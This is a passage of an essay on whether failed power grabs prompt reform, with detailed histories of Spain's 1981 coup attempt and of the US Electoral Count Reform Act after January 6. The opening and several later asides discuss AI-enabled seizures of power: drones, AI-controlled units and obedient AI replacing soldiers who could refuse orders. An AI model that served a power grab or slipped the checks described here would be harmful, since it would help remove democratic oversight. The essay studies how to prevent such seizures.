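David Krueger, who teaches responsible AI at the University of Montreal, disputes the assumption that governments need a catastrophe before they act. In *Warning Shots: A Theory* (2026), he argues that people wrongly compare AI with dangers that did not clearly threaten politicians' own lives, so politicians could usually wait for a disaster before acting. He argues that a single AI incident could kill everyone, and that politicians who understood this would treat the threat like a possible war with a rival power. His best comparison is with nuclear weapons, whose destructive potential governments seem to have understood before anyone had detonated one.

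A seizure of power would also threaten many politicians' own positions, but a president's allies might expect to gain from one, and the president might be the one plotting it. The nuclear comparison offers limited reassurance. Governments that recognized the danger early raced to build the bomb, and although the United States and the Soviet Union both claimed after the war to want complete disarmament, they never agreed on the details.

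One reader of Krueger's essay doubted that people reach such beliefs by reasoning and thought they usually need something visceral. It need not be real, and the reader suggested concrete fictional scenarios, videos or even a game. A defence ministry could go further and let a team try to take over the ministry's drones in an exercise while legislators watch. The exercise would have no victims, but viewers could dismiss it as staged more easily than a real attempt.

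Others think Soares judges warning shots by too narrow a measure. Even without a new law, an incident might persuade the leading AI companies to do more safety work or release new models more slowly. This would help less if a company's leader were the plotter, though rival companies and the leader's own engineers could still react. Accidents also provide detail that theory can't. One reply compares AI with aviation, where investigators already have political support and study crashes mainly to learn exactly what went wrong.

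In a reply to Soares, someone who works on improving institutions argues that new advisers, professional contacts and minor policy changes look like failures one at a time, but improve the odds of the next attempt. They say American activists normally allow six to ten years to win a major law and expect many failures on the way. One foundation spent eight years and $100 million campaigning before Medicare, the public health insurer for older Americans, gained the power to negotiate drug prices.

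The same sequence of small events can also make people indifferent, as Gwern expects. Much depends on whether each event leaves something lasting, such as a law or an experienced investigator. The 2014 moratorium on gain-of-function research left little in place after its repeal. Aviation kept its investigators and their records, and fatal accidents have become rarer than one in 20 million flight hours. A similar investigative body for attempted seizures would need, before its first case, the legal right to examine a company's models and logs, because a company under suspicion would have a strong incentive to refuse.

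## Spain before and after the coup attempt of 1981

Spain is a good place to test whether failed power grabs lead to reform, because at least seven risings or plots against its elected governments failed between 1932 and 1985. The only one widely known abroad is the capture of parliament on 23 February 1981, which Spaniards call 23-F. Many Spaniards credit its failure with securing their democracy, but scholars disagree about how much credit it deserves.

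### Warnings that taught little

In August 1932 General José Sanjurjo led a rising against the Second Republic, which had replaced the monarchy the year before. He took control of Seville, but other senior commanders did not join him, and the rising collapsed within days. Ten people died. About two weeks after the rising began, a court sentenced Sanjurjo to death. The government commuted the sentence to life imprisonment because it did not want to make him a martyr. Republicans knew that martyrs could help a cause, because two army captains had become heroes of theirs after the monarchy shot them for a failed rising in 1930.

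The Republic's next general election, in 1933, brought in a centre-right government, which freed Sanjurjo and his fellow conspirators through an amnesty in 1934. Most of them were prominent in the military rising of July 1936, which Sanjurjo would have led had he not died in a plane crash. Nearly 600,000 Spaniards died in the civil war that followed, according to *The 1981 coup d’état and trial in Spain* by the historian Charles Powell (2019; not the Powell who co-wrote the coup dataset). The Republic had recognized and punished the 1932 attempt, but a change of government undid the punishment. Conservative officers also resented the army reforms that the Republic had begun before the attempt, so reform may have helped to provoke it.

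General Francisco Franco won the civil war and ruled until his death in 1975. The politicians who built the new democracy chose not to reopen old crimes, and an amnesty law of October 1977 protected those who had served the dictatorship from prosecution. The law ruled out a purge of the army, the police or the courts, so many senior officers still owed their careers to Franco. They also had a newer grievance, because the Basque separatist group ETA and smaller far-left groups murdered some 300 soldiers, police officers and civil guards between the free election of 1977 and the coup attempt of 1981.

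In November 1978 the authorities uncovered Operación Galaxia, a plot named after the Madrid cafeteria where the conspirators met. They planned to storm the prime minister's residence and arrest the cabinet while King Juan Carlos was touring Latin America. The ringleaders were Antonio Tejero, a lieutenant colonel in the Civil Guard (a police force with military status), and Ricardo Sáenz de Ynestrillas, a police captain. A military court sentenced Tejero to seven months and Sáenz de Ynestrillas to six, but both went free because they had already spent that long awaiting trial. Nobody investigated how far the plot had spread.

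In October 1979 the government found that General Luis Torres Rojas was planning to seize the same residence and install a military directorate. He commanded the Brunete Armoured Division, the army's best-equipped unit, based near Madrid. Ministers kept the plot secret and in early 1980 made him military governor of La Coruña, in the far north-west.

Military judges were also lenient about insubordination. A general interrupted the defence minister's talk on the new constitution to shout that it was "a great lie", and a court martial convened by Jaime Milans del Bosch, the regional commander in Valencia, acquitted him. Tejero, Torres Rojas and Milans del Bosch all became leading figures in the coup attempt of 1981.

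Powell thinks that leniency emboldened them. Ministers could do little to make the courts harsher, because officers judged military crimes and the government could not yet appeal to civilian judges. But ministers chose to hide the 1979 plot, and people who had never heard of it could hardly demand reform. Powell and Thyne's list leaves out plots, so it would include neither plot.

### The night of 23 February

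By late 1980 Spain had high unemployment, and ETA had just had its deadliest year. On 5 November some 50 officers met in Madrid to discuss whether they could copy the generals who had taken power in Turkey two months earlier. Plotters evidently studied successful coups abroad as well as failed ones in Spain.

Olmeda (2003) explains in *The Process from Authoritarianism to Democracy in Spain* that the 1981 attempt consisted of three plans that its leaders never properly combined. Tejero would capture parliament. Milans del Bosch would proclaim military rule in Valencia and expected other regional commanders to follow him, as generals had done in the nineteenth century. General Alfonso Armada, a former head of the royal household, wanted a softer takeover. While the deputies were held captive, he would offer to lead an emergency government, much as Charles de Gaulle had returned to power in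 France in 1958.

Armada led Milans del Bosch to believe that the King was fed up with the prime minister, Adolfo Suárez, and wanted him replaced. Milans del Bosch was a devout monarchist and took this as royal approval. At a meeting on 18 January 1981, the conspirators agreed to give Armada one more month to become prime minister by peaceful means before they used force. Suárez resigned later that month, but the King backed another civilian, Leopoldo Calvo-Sotelo.

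Some plotters probably overrated their chances, which fits the hopeful argument about impatient plotters. MDZ's *España*, an Argentine news report on official files that the Spanish government released in 2026, describes a manuscript with a plan for a general to head the government. In the manuscript, the plan's viability is "very high" and its expected date is the spring of 1981.

At 6:23 p.m., as the deputies were voting on Calvo-Sotelo's appointment, Tejero arrived at parliament with about 300 civil guards. They fired at the ceiling and took the cabinet and all 350 deputies hostage. Tejero shouted that he was acting in the name of the King, and the policemen at the door let his men pass because they thought the raid was an anti-terrorist operation. In Valencia, Milans del Bosch sent tanks into the streets and issued a decree that copied several paragraphs from a 1936 edict.

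The plan began to fail at the Brunete division. Torres Rojas had travelled back from La Coruña to lead it into Madrid, and he told its commander, General Juste Fernández, that the King supported the rising. Juste had doubts, so he rang the palace and asked for Armada. The person who answered said Armada was not there and nobody was expecting him. The division quickly stood down the units preparing to advance, and Juste's call alerted the King to Armada's part in the plot.

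The King spent the evening telephoning the regional commanders. By Olmeda's count, four of the eleven military regions favoured the coup in the first round of calls, one wavered and six opposed it. Powell writes that once the King had made his position clear, the commanders invariably agreed to obey him, though Milans del Bosch gave in only after three conversations and a telex.

The officers who stopped the coup acted more out of obedience to the King than loyalty to the constitution. Guillermo Quintana Lacaci, the commander in Madrid, helped to stop it, but later told the defence minister that he would have stormed parliament if the King had ordered it. Both loyal officers and rebels claimed to be acting in the King's name, and hardly anybody mentioned the constitution.

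Olmeda explains the officers' behaviour with a threshold model borrowed from sociology. Each officer joins a coup only once a certain share of the army has joined. The instigators have a threshold of zero, while cautious conservatives have a high one because they have careers to lose. On this account, the absence of tanks in Madrid mattered as much as the King's words, because both kept the visible share of rebels too small to draw in the cautious majority. This fits Singh's view of coups as contests over what soldiers expect one another to do.

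The plotters also fell out. At half past midnight Armada entered parliament and told Tejero that he would propose a government under his own leadership, including two Socialists and two Communists, and that a plane would take the civil guards abroad. Tejero refused because he did not want Communists in the cabinet, refused again when Milans del Bosch urged him to accept, and ordered Armada out. Powell believes this quarrel doomed the coup. Armada's offer was probably the last chance for a compromise, but by then the tanks outside Madrid had already stood down and he had much less to bargain with.

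The King condemned the coup on television at 1:15 a.m. Major Ricardo Pardo Zancada brought a column of military police to parliament to join Tejero, although the coup was already failing, and the two men did not surrender until later that morning. The deputies walked out around midday, after almost 18 hours as hostages. Most Spaniards spent the night at home listening to the radio, and left-wing parties and unions told their members to do nothing. About three million people marched for democracy on 27 February, after the coup had failed.

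Juste was able to stop the tanks because he doubted what a fellow general told him and checked it. Designers could build a similar check into AI-controlled units by requiring them to confirm an order with several authorities before leaving their base.

### The first months

On 24 February the King asked the main party leaders to make sure that the public did not blame the whole army. Calvo-Sotelo, whom parliament elected the next day, formed the first Spanish government without a military member since the start of the civil war. A decree of March 1981 moved the job of watching the barracks from the intelligence branches of the army, navy and air force to the defence ministry's intelligence service, several of whose members had taken part in the coup attempt.

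In May parliament passed a Law for the Defence of the Constitution, which Spaniards often call the law for the defence of democracy. It widened the definition of terrorism to deal with violent separatism. The government also sent troops to seal the French border against ETA. The coup attempt thus led to a new role for the army in the fight against ETA, a conflict that had angered many officers.

The government took other measures to win over the armed forces. Spain joined NATO in May 1982, which pleased the more professional officers, especially in the navy and air force, and a July 1982 law guaranteed money for military investment. The government also limited prosecutions. Several hundred men had mobilized in Madrid and Valencia, but prosecutors charged only 32 members of the armed forces and Civil Guard and one civilian, who had allegedly supplied the buses for Tejero's men.

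### The trial and the appeal

The trial opened on 19 February 1982 before a court of 16 senior officers, only six of whom were lawyers. The court's first president had joined the 1936 rising as a cadet and was on friendly terms with Armada and Milans del Bosch. Most of the senior defendants claimed the King had helped to prepare the coup. Many of the junior ones said they had followed orders. But rules adopted in 1978 had freed soldiers from any duty to obey an order that was a crime against the constitution, and a law of November 1980 explicitly ruled out obedience as a defence in such cases.

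The defendants damaged their own reputations at the trial by accusing one another of treason and cowardice in front of more than 100 journalists and almost 100 military observers. Olmeda describes the trial as a "symbolic loss" for the armed forces, because men who claimed to defend military honour would not take responsibility for what they had done. Powell adds that it embarrassed officers who had sympathized with the coup. The ridicule fell on the plotters and made it harder for anyone in the military to admire them, whereas Gwern expects people to laugh at a clumsy attempt and forget the danger.

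The military court announced its sentences on 3 June 1982. Of the 32 defendants, 22 received less than three years, which allowed them to return to active duty. The government appealed to the Supreme Court, a civilian body, which gave its final ruling on 22 April 1983.

| Defendant | Military court, 1982 | Supreme Court, 1983 |
|---|---|---|
| Tejero | 30 years | 30 years |
| Milans del Bosch | 30 years | 30 years |
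| Armada | 6 years | 30 years |
| Torres Rojas | 6 years | 12 years |
| Pardo Zancada | 6 years | 12 years |
| All 32 defendants together | 122 years | 197 years |

In December 1982, before that ruling, the military's supreme court had tried to grant a partial pardon. The new Socialist government blocked it, and the public learned of this only much later.

The government could appeal only because of a law that parliament had passed in November 1980, about three months before the coup attempt. The parties had first raised the need for it in a set of agreements in 1977. Without it, the military court's verdict would have been final and Armada would have served at most six years. Kingdon stresses the value of having a finished solution when a crisis arrives, and here the solution was already in force. The law also slowed the proceedings by ruling out summary trials in peacetime. Under the old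 code, the court had been able to sentence Sanjurjo within two weeks, but the 1981 defendants waited 15 months for a verdict.

### Plots after the failure

Some officers remained defiant after the coup attempt failed in February 1981. In June the authorities uncovered another plot and arrested two colonels along with Sáenz de Ynestrillas, who had helped to plan Operación Galaxia. In November a military court gave Milans del Bosch's son one month's detention for publicly calling the King a "useless pig". The same court gave two months to a colonel who had written to a newspaper to warn that some officers still wanted a coup. About a month later, more than 100 officers and non-commissioned officers signed a manifesto against press coverage of the armed forces, claiming that the military did not need to be "professionalized, democratized, or purged". The government quickly arrested five of the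 manifesto's sponsors.

Three officers prepared the most serious of these plots for October 1982, shortly before the general election. They planned to storm the prime minister's residence and the royal palace, force the King to stand down, and put Milans del Bosch at the head of a junta. The new plan corrected a mistake from 1981, when the plotters had left the King free to use his telephone. A court later gave the ringleaders 12 years each, about twenty times what Tejero had received for a similar plan in 1978.

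One of the files released in 2026 also criticizes the mistake of "leaving the Bourbon free", meaning Juan Carlos, whose family name is Bourbon, but the file's date is uncertain. Gamereactor's *Juan Carlos passes the test of declassifying documents on the 1981 coup*, which relays reporting by the newspaper El País, places the manuscript in the home of José Crespo Cuspinera, an officer linked to later plotting. MDZ dates it to December 1980. If so, it predicted the weakness that wrecked the 1981 attempt. The plan of October 1982 is better evidence that plotters learn from failure, because it targeted the palace directly.

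The authorities broke up the last known plot in June 1985. They arrested nobody, and the public heard about it only in 1997. Ministers had treated Torres Rojas in much the same way in 1979, but this time no further attempt followed. Hiding a plot was perhaps less dangerous by 1985 because civilians had far more control over the army.

### Serra's reforms

The Socialists won a landslide in October 1982, and Felipe González, the new prime minister, made Narcís Serra, the mayor of Barcelona, his defence minister. The party had no worked-out military policy. Navajas Zubeldia writes in the Spanish study *No más golpes de Estado* ("No more coups") that the title phrase summed up the one concern González and Serra shared at the start. Many officers expected the Socialists to destroy them. Just before the new government took office, ETA murdered General Lago, who had opposed the 1981 coup attempt.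 González and Serra soon visited the Brunete division to show respect for the soldiers ETA had killed.

Serra moved slowly because he wanted to avoid comparison with Manuel Azaña. Officers remembered Azaña's reforms under the Republic as an attempt to crush the army. Serra's ministry spoke of "modernization" instead of reform. He also kept several of the previous minister's staff and kept his distance from the army's outspoken democrats, because he wanted professional support rather than political allies.

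His most important law came on 5 January 1984. Under the 1980 law, one line of command had ended with the joint chiefs of staff and another with the defence minister, so it was unclear who directed the armed forces. The new law put the prime minister in charge and gave the defence minister much more power. It also reduced the powers of the joint chiefs and created a single chief of the defence staff.

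Serra then offered officers a bargain. In June 1984 the government raised military pay, with increases ranging from 15.5% for sergeants to 33.2% for the highest generals and admirals. Over the next two years it set out to cut the number of officers and non-commissioned officers from 66,505 to 58,223. Those who left could keep their pay and sometimes gain a promotion. Serra later said he had persuaded the cabinet to accept the pay rise by pointing to the cuts.

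Serra also resisted pressure to use the army against ETA. After ETA murdered a captain in 1983, some officers wanted to join the fight, but the government refused to let them. Serra argued that sending in the army would support ETA's claim to be at war with the Spanish state. Navajas Zubeldia adds that it would have drawn soldiers further into politics.

Changes to military justice came last. A disciplinary law of November 1985 and a new military penal code in December replaced much of the code of 1945, which had extended military courts' power well beyond the army. In July 1987 parliament abolished the military's supreme court, which had tried to pardon the plotters, and gave its role to a chamber of the civilian Supreme Court that began work in May 1988.

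The 1985 reform also opened a loophole by letting the plotters still in prison ask for a review of their verdicts. Hoping to stay in the armed forces, they asked the old military court for one a few months before it closed. Serra, the minister who had brought military justice closer to civilian standards, later admitted that he had to make some appointments to the court to ensure that they remained excluded.

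### How much credit the coup deserves

Olmeda calls the coup a "turning point". He observes that the government that took office after it finally made civilian control its top priority, and that the trial discredited the hardliners. In his view, the way was already prepared for the Socialists. Powell gives more weight to Serra's programme than to the legacy of the coup. But the two accounts overlap, because Olmeda accepts that the new direction became a steady trend only under the Socialists, and Powell writes that the trial prepared the way for long-awaited reforms.

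Several reforms began before the coup attempt. Spain created a defence ministry in 1977, told soldiers in 1978 that they need not obey criminal orders, and reformed military justice in 1980. Navajas Zubeldia dates the end of the military transition to 1984 in law but later in practice. An official whom Serra kept on recalled that resistance to change stayed fierce until 1985 or 1986. Serra still needed pay rises and patience to win over the officer corps, so the failure of 1981 had not convinced it by itself.

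The coup also gets credit for Spain's later successes because Spaniards have made it part of their national story. *The failed 1981 coup* (Ruiz Terol, 2021) quotes the novelist Javier Cercas, who calls the coup "the foundational myth of the Spanish democracy".

Still, the coup attempt probably sped up reform. The government changed the intelligence service's duties within five weeks. Olmeda believes the coup attempt hastened the collapse of the governing centrist party, which helped the Socialists win their large majority. One scholar cited by Navajas Zubeldia argues that Serra could pass his 1984 law because the top commanders distrusted politicians less than they had in 1979. The plotters' disgrace, the passage of time and retirements may have contributed to that change.

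The earlier failures suggest that reform needed more than a failed coup. The 1978 and 1979 plots produced no public shock, because one ended in a trivial sentence and the other in silence. In 1981 people heard the shots on the radio, and the politicians who would write the reforms were themselves hostages. Sanjurjo's rising was public too, but the next government freed the men who led it. After 1981 the government that inherited the case was tougher on the plotters than the one before, and Serra remained minister until 1991. Spain's reform therefore needed a law already in place and a government that supported it and had years to work, as well as the plotters' failure.

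The kind of reform matters too. Governments that fear coups often divide their armies into rival forces, promote loyal officers and purge the rest. İlter Akarçay's *Demokrasilerde Darbe Geçirmezliğe Yakından Bakmak* (2020), a Turkish study of how democracies protect themselves from coups, finds that Spain relied on careful appointments, concessions and limited punishment, and brought the forces together under one command. These measures protected Spain without damaging the quality of its democracy, unlike the purges in Turkey after 2016.

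Unity also strengthened the prime minister. This suited a country where the danger came from generals, but it would do little to stop a prime minister who wanted to stay in office illegally. Soldiers could still refuse a criminal order, but obedient AI systems in their place would not. A country that copied Spain's reforms to prevent an AI-enabled coup by officers could therefore make a self-coup easier.

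### What the plotters gained

The plotters failed in their main aims. They did not install a military-backed government, and their coup attempt helped bring the Socialists to power. But the government addressed some of their complaints. The army received its role on the French border and its guaranteed investment, and the government protected the institution by treating the coup as the work of a small minority.

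Most of the men tried for the coup also fared better than officers who had supported democracy. Even after the Supreme Court's ruling, 20 of the 32 defendants could continue their military careers. In 1976 the army had expelled the leaders of the Democratic Military Union, a secret group of left-wing officers. Parliament did not meet their demands until 1986, and none of them ever resumed his career. The Civil Guard also kept its military status, although a bill from before the coup had proposed ending it.

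Regional autonomy is the most disputed case. Many officers saw the transfer of powers to the regions as a threat to Spanish unity. In 1982 the centrists and the Socialists passed a law, LOAPA, to harmonize the process and strengthen the central state, and many Catalan and Basque nationalists regarded it as a concession to the army. The Constitutional Court struck down important parts of it in August 1983. Olmeda mentions that the two parties reached agreements on regional legislation, terrorism and NATO after the coup attempt, but presents them as a way to manage difficult national questions. Both parties may have wanted a more uniform system anyway, so the coup attempt could have affected the law's timing without being its cause. Catalonia and the Basque Country kept the autonomy they had gained in 1979.

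The leaders did not serve their full terms. The government pardoned Armada on health grounds in December 1988, Milans del Bosch left prison in 1990, and Tejero left in 1996. Unlike Sanjurjo's amnesty, these releases came after the reforms had taken effect, and none of the men returned to command.

### The files released in 2026

The trial never established exactly who had known what. Armada would not accept responsibility, and the palace would not let him tell the court about a private conversation he had with the King ten days before the coup. Defence lawyers treated the palace's refusal as evidence that the King was guilty. The official files stayed closed for 45 years under a 1968 secrets law from the dictatorship.

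On 25 February 2026, two days after the anniversary of the coup attempt, the government published its declassified documents on it. Telecinco's *Los secretos del 23F al descubierto* (2026) counts 153 units from the defence, interior and foreign ministries, while *Declassification of papers on Spain's 1981 coup gives new insights* (de las Heras, 2026) counts 167 documents and 1,228 pages. The government described them as everything it had found so far, according to Infobae's *Moncloa hará públicos a partir de las 13.00 horas los documentos desclasificados* (2026). They do not include the court file, which remains with the Supreme Court. Tejero died the day they were published, aged 93.

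Horowitz reports in *España desclasifica los archivos del golpe de Estado fallido de 1981* that the declassified files contained no shocking revelations and left the King's reputation as a defender of democracy intact or even strengthened it. They did add detail about how dangerous the night was. According to The Leader's *Spain releases 23-F coup files as coup leader dies, 45 years on* (2026), one report estimated that a police assault on parliament would have killed 80 to 110 people, and the files implicate six intelligence officers. In 2003, more than twenty years after the coup attempt, Olmeda wrote that the military still controlled the intelligence service and military education.

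Spain has also yet to reform its secrecy rules. Cuatro's *Las incógnitas del 23F* (2026) notes that the country had declassified secret papers only eleven times in 58 years. In July 2025 the government approved a bill that would open files automatically after fixed periods of between 4 and 45 years, but it struggled to find a majority in parliament. Solé Altimira's *Las desclasificaciones a la carta del Gobierno* (September 2026) reported that parliament had still not passed the bill, so Franco's secrets law remained in force.

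## The United States after January 6, 2021

A sitting president led the attempt in the United States, whereas soldiers had led the one in Spain, and much of the American attempt consisted of legal argument. Donald Trump lost the election of November 2020 to Joe Biden and tried to stay in office by having Congress reject or replace the electoral votes of states he had lost. On January 6, 2021, a crowd of his supporters broke into the Capitol and stopped the count for several hours. Congress finished counting early the next morning and declared Biden the winner.

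The main legal reform that followed was the Electoral Count Reform Act, which Biden signed on December 29, 2022. It rewrote the procedure that Trump's lawyers had tried to use, so one can compare the reform with the attempt almost clause by clause.

### How the plan used the old law

Each American state appoints electors, normally those pledged to the candidate who won its popular vote. They meet in their own states in December and send their votes to Washington, where the two houses of Congress count them together on January 6. The vice president presides, because the Constitution makes that person president of the Senate. There are 538 electors, so a candidate normally needs 270 votes to win. The count is usually routine, and in 1997 it took 24 minutes.

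Congress passed the Electoral Count Act in 1887, after several states sent it rival sets of votes in the disputed election of 1876. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Counting Electoral Votes* (updated in December 2020), Congress was supposed to accept a state's result if the state had settled any dispute at least six days before its electors met. If two state authorities each claimed to have settled the dispute, or if nobody had, a slate of electors counted only if both houses agreed on it. If the houses disagreed, the slate certified by the governor counted, but it was unclear whether that tie-breaker also applied to disputes a state had already settled. On December 1, 2020, the election scholar Edward Foley called this part of the law "impenetrable" in the *Washington Post* and urged Congress to fix it before it was too late.

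Two weeks later, groups of Trump supporters met in seven states that Biden had won, cast votes as if they were the states' electors, and sent them to Washington. Kenneth Chesebro, a lawyer advising the Trump campaign, had first justified these votes as a precaution in case a court overturned a state's result after the electors met. By December 9 he was suggesting that a court, a state legislature or Congress could recognize the unauthorized electors after they voted.

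The law professor John Eastman based a larger plan on these slates. In his memo *January 6 scenario*, he claimed that seven states had sent "dual slates of electors". The Volokh Conspiracy (2021), a legal blog, calls that claim false, and no governor had certified any of the Trump slates. But his plan required only the appearance of doubt. In an email of December 23, Eastman (2020) argued that the existence of several slates showed that each was uncertain, and added, "That should be enough." Trump's supporters had created the doubt that Eastman cited as a reason to act. Eastman also advised against Senate hearings on the 1887 Act, because they could "invite counter views".

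Eastman claimed in the memo that the vice president alone resolved disputes over votes, while members of Congress could only watch. If Vice President Mike Pence set aside the seven states' 84 electoral votes, 454 would remain. Trump's 232 votes would then exceed the 228 needed for a majority, and Biden would have 222. If Democrats insisted that a winner still needed 270, the House of Representatives would choose the president with one vote for each state, and Republicans controlled most of the state delegations.

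Members of Congress could also delay the result by objecting to states' electoral votes. Under the 1887 Act, one senator and one representative could force both houses to stop counting and debate a state's votes for up to two hours. Objections to all seven states would have meant up to 14 hours of debate, plus time to vote on each objection. Trump's allies wanted the delay because they hoped legislatures in some of these states would withdraw their support for Biden's electors.

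Pence's lawyer, Greg Jacob, advised him that nobody had ever done what Eastman proposed, and Pence refused. As he opened each state's votes, he announced that the parliamentarians, who advise Congress on procedure, had told him these were the only votes from that state that came with a certificate from a state authority.

The plan depended only partly on the old law's vagueness. According to a post on Election Law Blog, Eastman wanted Pence to bypass the 1887 Act and declare it unconstitutional. The Act favoured Biden, because governors in all seven states had certified his electors, and the certified electors would have prevailed if the two houses disagreed. The plan would have caused a constitutional crisis and still failed, according to the post. Nancy Pelosi, the Speaker of the House, would have served as acting president until Congress completed a proper count, and Biden would then have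 taken office. Still, the confusing law helped Trump's lawyers present the plan as one of several possible readings, and a clearer law would have made that harder.

### What Congress changed

The new rules, in the U.S. Code's *Presidential Elections and Vacancies* (2022), limit the vice president to "solely ministerial duties", meaning tasks that involve no judgement, with a few exceptions such as keeping order. They explicitly deny the vice president any power to accept or reject electors alone, or to resolve disputes about them. This is the most direct answer to Eastman, but a vice president who considered the old Act unconstitutional could say the same about the new one. Congress added a clause that keeps the remaining provisions in force if a court strikes one down.

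Each state can now have only one valid slate. The governor must certify the state's electors at least six days before they meet, unless state law on election day gave that job to another official. The certificate must carry the state seal, the vote totals and at least one security feature, and Congress must treat it as conclusive. Congress cannot count the votes of a group that meets and votes without this certificate, as Trump's supporters did in 2020.

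This makes a dishonest governor more dangerous, so the Act relies on judges to correct a false certificate. If a court orders a new certificate before the electors meet, it replaces the governor's, and Congress must accept federal courts' rulings on questions of federal law. If a presidential or vice-presidential candidate challenges a certificate under federal law, two appeals judges and one district judge hear the case and must decide it as fast as they can. The losing side can then go straight to the Supreme Court. The Act still allows other kinds of lawsuits.

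A governor who waited until the deadline would leave little time for a trial, an appeal and a new certificate. In 2024 the certificates were due on December 11 and the electors met on December 17, six days later. Judges could act sooner if a governor openly refused to certify. The Congressional Research Service's *Joint Session of Congress for Counting Electoral Votes for President* (2024) cites the law professor Derek Muller, who argues that the Act gives governors a clear legal duty that state courts can enforce.

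The deadline also favours certainty over accuracy. In 1960 Hawaii's governor certified Richard Nixon's electors, but a recount that ended in late December showed that John F. Kennedy had won the state. The governor certified Kennedy's electors on January 4, 1961. Nixon, who was presiding over the count as vice president, proposed accepting them "without the intent of establishing a precedent", and Congress agreed. Under the 2022 Act, Kennedy's certificate would have come too late, and Congress would probably have had to count Hawaii's votes for Nixon or reject them.

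Congress also repealed a provision on "failed" elections. The Congressional Research Service's *The Electoral Count Act and Presidential Elections* (2022) explains that a state that "failed to make a choice" on election day could appoint its electors later, in whatever way its legislature chose. Nobody had defined failure, so a legislature that disliked the result could have alleged fraud and chosen electors itself. States must now appoint electors on election day, under laws they passed beforehand. The only exception lets a state change its voting period after an "extraordinary and catastrophic" event beyond its control, if existing state law provides for this. The Act does not list such events, so a court might have to decide whether a storm or a cyberattack qualified.

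The Act also settles how many votes a candidate needs when some are missing. If a state fails to appoint its electors, or Congress finds that they were not lawfully certified, the total shrinks and so does the number needed for a majority. This keeps the choice away from the House, but it could reward obstruction in a close election. If a candidate leading 270 to 268 lost a state's ten electors this way, a majority would be 265 of the remaining 528, and the rival would win with 268. To bring this about, somebody would have to defeat the courts or win a vote in both houses.

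### Which objections Congress would still hear

An objection now needs written support from one-fifth of each house, which is 20 senators and 87 representatives when every seat is filled. It takes five vacancies in a house to lower that house's threshold by one.

Congress has debated four objections to electoral votes since 1887. The table shows how many members signed each one and how many voted for it, using figures from the Congressional Research Service.

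| Objection | Senators who signed | Representatives who signed | Senate votes in favour | House votes in favour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| North Carolina, 1969 | 6 | 37 | 33 | 170 |
| Ohio, 2005 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 31 |
| Arizona, 2021 | 8 | 59 | 6 | 121 |
| Pennsylvania, 2021 | 1 | 78 | 7 | 138 |
| Needed for a debate now | 20 | 87 | | |

Neither of the 2021 objections had enough signatures in either house to be heard under the new rule. But one signature from each house was enough in 2021, so the objectors had no reason to collect more, and the votes are a better guide to how much support they could have found. In the House, 121 members voted to reject Arizona's electoral votes and 138 to reject Pennsylvania's, well above the 87 signatures now required. In the Senate, only six and seven members did, respectively.

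The riot may have reduced Senate support for the objections, since eight senators signed the Arizona objection beforehand and only six voted for it afterwards. No senator chose to debate the Pennsylvania objection when it came up that night. But even the dozen or so senators who had announced before January 6 that they would object would have fallen well short of 20.

Only the North Carolina objection had enough supporters in both houses to pass the new test, if all of them had signed it. It concerned an elector who voted for George Wallace although the state's voters had chosen Nixon, and Congress counted his vote anyway.

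The House's reform bill would have required one-third of each chamber to support an objection, or 34 senators and 145 representatives. A determined party could meet the lower threshold that became law, since 20 senators are two-fifths of a party with 50 seats. The new threshold mainly prevents a few members from causing delay. Removing a state's votes still takes a majority in both houses, as it did under the 1887 Act, so the new law offers limited protection against a party that controls both houses and is willing to ignore the result.

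The Act does narrow the grounds for objecting. Members can object that a state's electors were not lawfully certified, or that an elector's vote was not "regularly given", a phrase Congress kept from the 1887 Act and still did not define. Both objections in 2021 relied on that phrase, though the members who made them complained about matters such as registration deadlines, drop boxes and signature checks. Muller and another law professor, Richard Pildes, argue that the phrase covers only problems that arise after a state appoints its electors, such as an elector voting under duress. On that reading, the 2021 complaints would not be valid grounds. But the members who vote on an objection also decide what the phrase means.

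### Why this bill passed

Reformers could draw on years of work. Scholars had criticized the 1887 Act for decades, and in 2019 Foley had published a study of what might go wrong in a disputed election. The staff of a House committee published detailed proposals in January 2022, and a group of senators released a draft bill the next month. In Senate testimony that August, Muller listed seven aims of the bill then under discussion and noted that both earlier proposals shared them. This process is close to what Kingdon calls softening.

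The bill also had support from outside the Democratic Party. The Cato Institute, a libertarian research organisation, published its own model statute. The bill had 39 cosponsors from both parties, including the Senate's Democratic and Republican leaders (Senator Collins's office, *Electoral Count Reform Act of 2022*, 2022), and a Senate committee approved it by 14 votes to 1. The House had passed a rival bill (Congressional Record, *Presidential Election Reform Act*, 2022) by 229 to 203, with only nine Republican votes. The Senate's version became law because its sponsors attached it to a large spending bill that Congress had to pass before the end of the year. The Senate approved the package by 68 to 29 on December 22 (Ballotpedia, *Electoral Count Reform and Presidential Transition Improvement Act of 2022*).

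Other proposals fared worse, although all of them responded to some of the same events:

- **An independent commission.** In May 2021 the House voted 252 to 175 for a commission to investigate the attack, with members chosen equally by the two parties. The Senate voted 54 to 35 in favour, six votes short of the 60 needed to overcome a filibuster. The House then created its own select committee.
- **The Protecting Our Democracy Act.** This long bill would have limited presidents' emergency powers, helped Congress to enforce subpoenas and protected the government's internal watchdogs. The House passed it by 220 to 208 in December 2021, with one Republican in favour, but the Senate never voted on it.
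- **Insurrection Act reform.** The Insurrection Act, which dates from 1807, lets a president use troops inside the country and leaves most of the judgement to the president. Members of the Oath Keepers, a militia group, had hoped that Trump would use it to stay in power. Proposals to narrow it did not become law.

Mitch McConnell, the Senate's Republican leader, opposed the commission but cosponsored the Electoral Count Reform Act. A commission would have spent months examining the conduct of Trump and of Republican members of Congress, possibly until close to an election. The Act assigned no blame and applied equally to both parties. Republicans also had their own reason to limit the vice president's role, because Kamala Harris, a Democrat, would preside over the next count.

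The Act also took little power from anyone in office at the time. Few politicians wanted vice presidents to choose the winner of an election, and presidents kept their emergency powers. The other two bills would have restricted presidents, so Democrats would have been limiting Biden, a president from their own party. Even a president sympathetic to such limits has little reason to push hard for them.

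Timing also limited reform. The House committee's final report made 11 recommendations, and the first in the January 6 Committee's *Recommendations* was to reform the 1887 Act. Roll Call's *House Jan. 6 panel releases final report on 18-month investigation* (2022) notes that the committee published them hours before the House finished its work for the year, when the Senate had already left. Only the reform of the 1887 Act, which was already moving through Congress, passed before the new House took over, and the other recommendations were left to its Republican majority.

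After a failed AI-enabled power grab, some reforms might pass while others fail, as happened after January 6. Many politicians from both parties could accept a rule that no single officer may command a drone fleet, as they accepted the Electoral Count Reform Act. Limits on a president's own use of military AI would probably meet the resistance that stopped the other bills. An inquiry would be hardest to agree on if members of one party had helped the plotter.

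### The count of January 6, 2025

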